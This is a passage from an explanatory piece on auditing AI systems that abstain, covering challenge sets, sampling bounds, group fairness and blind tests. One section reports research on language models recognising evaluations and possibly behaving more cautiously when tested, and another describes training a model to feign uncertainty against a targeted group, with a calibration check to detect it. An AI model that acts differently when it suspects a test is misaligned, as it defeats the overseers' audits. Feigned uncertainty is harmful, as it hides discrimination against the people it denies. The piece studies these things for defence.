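In New York, the AUROC of a model that predicts missed appointments fell by up to 0.084 in severe weather, from a baseline of 0.646. The model also predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so a chart of overall performance would not have shown this error. Dividing the data into groups can reveal such errors, but each extra group produces more false alarms.

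### Results already released

When a control fails, the fault may have started at any time since the last good control. Some laboratories used to hold a batch's results until the controls at both ends had passed. Most now release results continuously, so many wrong results may be released before anyone notices the fault.

US regulations require a laboratory to evaluate all patients' results since the last acceptable run. Surveyor Newsletter's *Quality Review, Labs* (2024) reports that inspectors cited laboratories that had corrected a fault, for example by recalibrating the analyzer, but had not evaluated those results.

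A laboratory can sometimes evaluate a result without measuring the sample again. *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control* (Westgard, 2023) describes retesting everything as the safest option, but large laboratories often can't do this. Some retest the last ten samples and continue backwards in tens until a group shows no significant difference. Others retest only abnormal results, or results close to a level at which a doctor would change the treatment.

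Working backwards ten requests at a time is a poor method for finding intermittent faults. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, as Anthropic's routing bug did in its worst hour, there is a 17% chance (0.84¹⁰) that none of the last ten was affected, in which case the search would stop after the first batch.

Stored X-rays don't deteriorate or run out as blood samples do, so an AI operator can more easily rerun them. If the hospital runs its controls each morning and they fail on Thursday, it can put all 500 X-rays received since Wednesday morning through the repaired system. A radiologist then reviews every reading that changed, starting with those that went from "no fracture" to "fracture", and the hospital contacts the patients whose reports were wrong. The hospital should also rerun the X-rays that the system rejected, since it may have rejected some wrongly. Running the controls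 every four hours instead of once a day would cut the number of X-rays to rerun to about 80.

This works only if the hospital has kept the inputs, the outputs and the version of the software that produced each output. The log that Noori and colleagues designed records all three, and can store a reference to a large image instead of copying it.

Language models complicate the comparison because their answers can change between runs even when nothing is wrong. An operator can measure this variation by also rerunning requests from before the fault. If 3% of those answers change in substance, compared with 9% of answers from the suspect period, about a third of the changes in the suspect period are probably ordinary variation. A person still has to review every changed answer from that period, because the percentages don't show which ones the fault affected.

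## Auditing how a system abstains

Control inputs and daily charts alert staff when a system changes. An audit, a periodic review by people who don't run the system, can also find faults that have been there from the start. It has five steps, each of which can reveal something the others can't.

| Step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Obtain the written criteria | A rule that is missing, untested or different from the software's setting |
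| Run a challenge set | How the system handles faults too rare to turn up in a sample of live cases |
| Review accepted inputs | How often missed rejections and silent failures happen in use |
| Review rejected inputs | How many rejections were needless, and what happened to the patients |
| Compare groups | Problems that affect some people far more than the average suggests |

### The written criteria

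The auditor first asks for the acceptance criteria, the test results behind each cut-off and a list of the exceptions staff have approved. The auditor can then find some faults without looking at any X-rays, such as software set to allow 4 pixels of blur when the criteria allow only 3.

Many organizations will have no test results to show. In 2019, the *European survey on preanalytical sample handling* found that most laboratories with separate hemolysis limits for each test had taken them from the manufacturer, and nearly two thirds of these laboratories had not verified them. A hospital that copies cut-offs from its AI model's vendor without verifying them will also have no results to show.

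### Building the challenge set

The best challenge sets contain pairs of inputs that differ by a single fault, like the paired tasks in AgentAbstain. The system passes a pair only if it accepts the fit input and rejects the unfit one. For the wrist X-ray model, the pairs might be:

| Fit input | Unfit partner |
|---|---|
| A side view with 2.5 pixels of blur | The same view with 3.5 pixels (the limit is 3) |
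| An X-ray of the whole wrist | The same X-ray with the end of the bone cut off |
| A file sent with the right patient's request | The same file sent with another patient's request |
| A request with both views | The same request with one view missing |

Two experts should label each input as fit or unfit without seeing the system's verdict. If they disagree, the auditor can score the input separately as borderline.

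If the auditor blurs an X-ray and saves it again, the new file may be compressed differently from the original, and the system may respond to that difference instead of the blur. The auditor should therefore save the sharp original again in the same way. The audit should also include some pairs that consist of a real blurred X-ray and its retake.

### Reviewing accepted inputs

A challenge set can't show how often failures occur in use, because the auditor chose how many unfit inputs to include. To estimate that rate, the auditor draws a random sample of inputs that the system accepted and has experts review them. The experts should record missed rejections and silent failures separately.

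Finding no silent failures doesn't mean there are none. For a clean random sample of n cases, the upper limit p on the rate comes from the same equation as Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit for a model that makes no errors:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 300 cases contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases with no failures. If the sample contains failures, the limit is higher.

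| Silent failures found | Upper limit | With 300 cases | With 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5% | 0.35% |

The same arithmetic applies to the challenge set. If the system rejects all 30 X-rays with one kind of fault, it could still fail to reject about 10% of such X-rays.

These limits assume reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of 1.25% instead of 1% (3 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 300). Reviewers do better with evidence the system didn't have, such as a later scan of the same wrist. They should also give their own reading before they see the model's.

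England's eye-screening program already samples cases this way. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues report in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* that a second person checks every set of photographs in which the first human grader found disease, and 10% of the sets in which the first grader found none.

### Oversampling near the cut-off

An input that barely passed a check is more likely to be unfit than one that passed easily. The auditor can therefore review more of these borderline cases, but must then correct for oversampling them.

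Suppose the hospital accepted 96,000 X-rays during the audit period. Of these, 6,000 were close to a cut-off and 90,000 were well clear of it. The auditor reviews 500 from each group.

| | Near the cut-off | Well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,000 | 90,000 |
| Reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| X-rays that each reviewed one represents | 12 | 180 |
| Silent failures found | 15 | 1 |
| Estimated silent failures | 15 × 12 = 180 | 1 × 180 = 180 |

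The weighted estimate is 360 failures in 96,000 X-rays, or about 0.4%. The unweighted rate in the sample, 16 in 1,000 or 1.6%, is far too high because half the sample was borderline.

Half of that estimate comes from the single failure in the second column, so the total is very uncertain. The upper limit for one failure in the table is 4.7/500, or about 0.95%, which would mean about 850 silent failures among the clear X-rays alone.

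In this example, the overall estimate is no more precise than one from a simple random sample of 1,000. However, the auditor learns more about the cut-off, because the sample contains 15 borderline failures instead of about two. If the auditor mainly wants the overall rate, a split of about 200 borderline and 800 clear X-rays would reduce the standard error from about 186 failures to 160. Reviewing only borderline cases would miss any confident misreadings that are far from every cut-off.

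### Reviewing rejected inputs

Rejected inputs are harder to judge because the system usually gives no result for them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the same problem in decisions about people. A lender, for example, finds out whether someone repays only after giving them a loan, so measurements based only on accepted applicants can be misleading.

A hospital can audit a model's abstentions by running the model on stored copies of the X-rays it rejected, without releasing the results. The auditor compares these readings with the replacement X-rays or a radiologist's findings.

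A correct reading doesn't prove that the rejection was false. Suppose the hospital rejected 4,000 wrist X-rays, the auditor samples 400 of them, and the model reads 300 correctly. If 80% of the sampled wrists are unbroken, a program that always answered "no fracture" would get 320 right. The reviewers must therefore also judge whether each X-ray was fit to be read. If they find that 70 were fit and the model read 60 of those correctly, then 15% of the sample was falsely rejected, which gives an estimate of 600 false rejections among the 4,000.

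The auditor should also find out what happened to each patient in the sample. Some may never have received a result. In the 78-institution study, nobody replaced roughly one in five rejected specimens within six hours.

### How exclusions flatter accuracy

Suppose 100 patients have an eye disease. Fifteen of them have ungradable photographs, and the system detects the disease in 80 of the other 85. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, depends on how the auditor counts those 15 patients.

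| Treatment of the 15 ungradable patients | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Left out | 80/85 = 94% |
| Counted as missed | 80/100 = 80% |
| All referred to an eye doctor | 95/100 = 95% |

The 94% figure leaves out 15 patients who may have received no care. The 95% figure counts them, but it is correct only if the clinic refers them all. If only nine of the 15 reach a doctor, 89 of the 100 patients get the care they need.

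Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, tested an AI system on 587 patients in Dominica. A human grader couldn't grade either eye of 52 patients, but the system gave a result for every image. The study counted these 52 patients as needing a referral, because someone had to examine their eyes.

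| Treatment of the 52 ungradable patients | Needed a referral | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 215 | 175 | 81.4% |
| Included, with the AI system's results | 267 | 207 | 77.5% |
| Included, if the system had referred them all | 267 | 227 | 85.0% |

The counts imply that the system gave 20 of the 52 a negative result. The system normally asks for another photograph when the quality is poor, but the researchers didn't use this feature because they ran the system only after the screening had ended. The result shows what can happen without a working quality check. An audit should also publish its counts so that readers can check its figures. The paper gives the first sensitivity as 80.4% in some places and 81.4% in others, and a reader can confirm from the counts that 81.4% is right.

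The choice can even change which product looks best. Rudnicka and colleagues compared eight systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. With ungradable cases left out, NEC's system detected 98.7% of patients who needed a referral and EyeArt 98.2%. With those cases included, EyeArt led by 97.8% to 95.9%. (NEC's system also flagged far more patients who didn't need a referral.)

Published studies often don't provide enough information for this comparison. Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* reports on a 2025 analysis of 17 EyeArt studies with 162,695 examinations. The studies didn't define or count ungradable images in a standard way, and often didn't explain how the system processed them. The combined sensitivity of 95% is therefore hard to apply to a clinic where many photographs are ungradable.

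### Comparing groups

Exclusions can also hide differences between groups. In the London study, a system called MONA detected 90.2% of cases in patients under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over, a gap of 14 percentage points. Including ungradable cases doubled the gap to 28 points (87.4% and 59.1%), probably because cataracts and small pupils make older people's eyes harder to photograph. The differences were mainly in milder disease. All eight systems detected at least 95.8% of cases in the most severe category.

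Abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. When they withheld the least confident half of the model's answers on one text dataset, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell as the model abstained more often.

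A model can be confidently wrong about one group. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then confidently misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. A stricter confidence cut-off keeps many of these errors and discards correct answers with lower confidence.

Jones and colleagues also propose a benchmark for fair abstention. It releases as many right and wrong answers as the real system does, but picks them at random from all groups combined. Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays, 880 correctly and 120 incorrectly, and the system releases 600 of the right readings and 30 of the wrong ones. On average, the benchmark would release 68% of each group's right readings (600/880) and 25% of its wrong ones (30/120).

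| | Group A (900 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without abstention | 90/900 = 10% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Error rate with abstention | 15/580 = 2.6% | 15/50 = 30% |
| Error rate under the benchmark | 3.9% | 13.6% |

The system withholds half of group B's readings, but the error rate among the rest is as high as before. Only group A's error rate falls. Jones and colleagues found that the problem shrank considerably when they trained models to be similarly accurate for all groups before any abstention, but this requires knowing each person's group during training.

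More recent work shows that changing the confidence score doesn't reliably solve the problem. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three image models on birds photographed against land or water backgrounds. They set one cut-off for everyone, aiming to answer 80% of the images, and measured the coverage gap:

coverage gap = overall coverage − coverage of the least-answered group

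When confidence was measured as the difference between the scores of the two most likely answers, the coverage gap was 13 to 22 points. Using only the top answer's score reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised errors in the worst group by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it didn't reduce the coverage gap.

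Adding random noise to the scores also makes coverage more equal, but causes more errors. If a seller offers a "fairer" score, the buyer should therefore check that it works better than noise. On the second dataset, the top-answer score failed this test for one of the three models.

Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the system answered at least 25 of its cases. Even that minimum is low, because 25 answers without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of about 11%. Small groups need oversampling, just as borderline cases do. Broad categories can also hide problems. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups differently, and that most fairness checks don't test for this.

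Unequal abstention may also be illegal. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyze UK equality law using the example of loan applications. If a model is less certain about a minority group because it has seen less data about them, a larger share of these applicants will go to slow manual review, even if they are just as likely to repay. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination even though the certainty cut-off is the same for everyone. They consider it legally safer to show the loan officer the prediction with a warning than to withhold it, but say it is uncertain whether this leads to better decisions.

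### External quality assessment

Laboratories supplement their own audits with external quality assessment, in which an outside organization regularly sends the same samples to many laboratories without telling them the correct values. Each laboratory measures the samples and returns its results, which the organizer compares with the known values or with the other laboratories' results.

Kristensen's *How to handle the haemolysis index* lists two Nordic schemes that cover the index by sending out simulated faulty samples. The Danish organization DEKS sends them three times a year, and the Swedish organization Equalis four times a year. Without such checks, laboratories may release wrong results or hold back correct ones.

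In a 2019 European survey, 16% of laboratories took part in a scheme for the index, compared with about half in Finland in 2020 and more than four fifths in Norway in 2023. But only 19% of the Norwegian laboratories ran their own control samples for the index. In the others, drift that began just after one external test could go unnoticed until the next.

An external scheme for AI could send the same fit and unfit X-rays to every hospital that uses a given type of model and compare the results, which no hospital could do alone. If one hospital's system accepted cropped X-rays that the others rejected, the organizer would know where to look for a fault.

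The error rate measured in a test of forensic examiners can depend heavily on how "inconclusive" answers are scored. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) discuss a 2023 test in which about 280 examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. For the three difficult bullets, 19% of the answers were false matches, 48% were "inconclusive" and 32% were correct.

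An "inconclusive" answer is an abstention. If the organizer leaves these answers out, 37% of the remaining ones are wrong (161 of 433). Including the easy fourth bullet, which almost everyone got right, lowers the overall rate of false matches to 14%. The same test can therefore give an error rate of 14%, 19% or 37%. Scurich and Albright want tests to include items of varied difficulty, count every answer and state how they score inconclusive ones.

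### Blind tests and models that recognize them

In most such schemes, laboratories know which samples are tests. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that laboratories may measure a test sample several times and report the average, even though they measure an ordinary sample only once. Some reportedly stop other work and recalibrate their instruments first. In a blind test, staff don't know that a sample is a test.

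*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory disguised tests as police cases. A separate quality team invented names and addresses, used the police's own packaging and aimed to make tests 5% of casework. The officers named on the requests knew about the tests, so they wouldn't expose one if an analyst called.

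Analysts completed 901 test cases and recognized 51 as tests. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer, consecutive case numbers on several blood kits, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. Analysts earned a gift card for spotting a test and lost $1 for a wrong guess, and the quality team used their explanations of what gave the tests away to improve the disguises.

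The laboratory counted all 901 cases as satisfactory, but most were blood-alcohol and drug tests, and only 16 were DNA cases. Sixteen cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of about 17%. The laboratory also counted a case as satisfactory even though staff had overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint processing. It later added another check to prevent this.

A blind test of a language model has to be concealed from the model as well as the staff. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies did better than its predecessors. These figures measure how well the models can detect tests when asked, and the models may not check for signs of a test otherwise.

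Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because it mentioned being tested so often. If a model is more cautious during tests, an audit will overstate how often the model abstains on unfit inputs in real use.

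Real conversations are harder for a model to recognize as tests than invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes replaying past conversations with a new model before its release. For types of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts. OpenAI still considers targeted tests better for rare but severe problems.

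An auditor could adapt this method by removing the attachment from a real request. The rest of the conversation would remain genuine, and the original request would be the fit partner. But outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public ones could replace them.

A blind test for AI also needs these precautions:

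- Test cases arrive through the normal channels, at ordinary times and from ordinary accounts, so neither the model nor the operator can give them special treatment.
- A team independent of the operator prepares them and keeps the answers secret.
- Someone prevents real consequences. A hospital must keep an invented fracture out of a real patient's record, and an agent must not send real money.
- The auditor measures how recognizable the tests are, for example by asking the model afterwards to separate them from real cases. An AUROC near 0.5 means the disguise worked.

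The auditor can also run the same inputs twice, once as an open test and once disguised as ordinary use. If a model rejects 90% of the unfit inputs in the open test but only 70% in the disguised one, the lower figure is the better estimate of its rejection rate in real use.

### Pretending to be uncertain

An operator can also abuse abstention to deny people a service. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that doesn't want certain customers. Openly refusing them might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model "uncertain" about them and sends them into a long and discouraging review.

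Rabanser and colleagues show that this is possible with a small change to the training. For customers outside the targeted group, the model trains normally. Within the group, training rewards it for giving the right answer only slightly more probability than the wrong one:

probability of the right answer = ε + (1 − ε)/C

Here C is the number of possible answers and ε is a small number that the lender chooses. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60%. The model still gives the right answer the higher probability, but a cut-off of 80%, for example, would reject almost everyone in the group.

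One experiment targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy for them was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after, so an audit that measured only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

Checking the model's calibration can reveal the trick, because answers given with about 60% confidence would be right 94% of the time. The auditor therefore runs the model on a reference set of labeled cases and checks calibration at every confidence level.

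A dishonest lender could submit fake confidence scores, and even an honest lender may not want to reveal its model. The proposed solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove to the auditor that a fixed model produced the scores and that they pass the check, without revealing anything else about the model.

The check works only if the reference set includes enough people from the targeted group. A failed check also doesn't prove dishonesty, because many models are poorly calibrated by accident. The proof took less than half a second per case for the small loan model, but Rabanser and colleagues estimate that it would take more than five minutes per photograph for an image model. An operator could also discriminate without altering the model's confidence, for instance by applying a stricter blur limit to one clinic's photographs. Comparing false rejections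 between groups could reveal this too.

### What the audit report should state

An audit report should give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can choose their own denominators. For the X-ray hospital, the main entries might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Fracture model 5.3 and blur check 2.1; 100,000 X-rays over 200 days |
| Written criteria | Eight criteria, seven with test results behind them; the blur limit in the software matches the document |
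| Challenge set | 176 of 200 pairs fully correct; worst on cropped X-rays (31 of 50) |
| Coverage | 96,000 of 100,000 (96%) |
| False rejections | About 600 of the 4,000 rejections (15%), from a review of 400 |
| Missed rejections | About 960 of the 96,000 accepted X-rays (1%), from a weighted review of 1,000 |
| Silent failures | About 360 (0.4%) from the same review; the true number could plausibly be around 1,000 |
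| Group differences | Coverage of 90% for patients aged 75 or over (9,000 of 10,000) and 97% for younger ones (87,000 of 90,000); too few reviewed cases to compare error rates |
| Outcomes after rejection | 3,200 replaced, 600 read by a radiologist, 120 no longer needed, 80 with no recorded result |
| Method | The operator knew about the audit but not which files were tests; staff recognized 6 of 400 |

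The report should also name the auditors, state who paid them and explain how they defined a fit input. The hospital should deal first with the 80 patients who have no recorded result, since some of them may have an untreated fracture.
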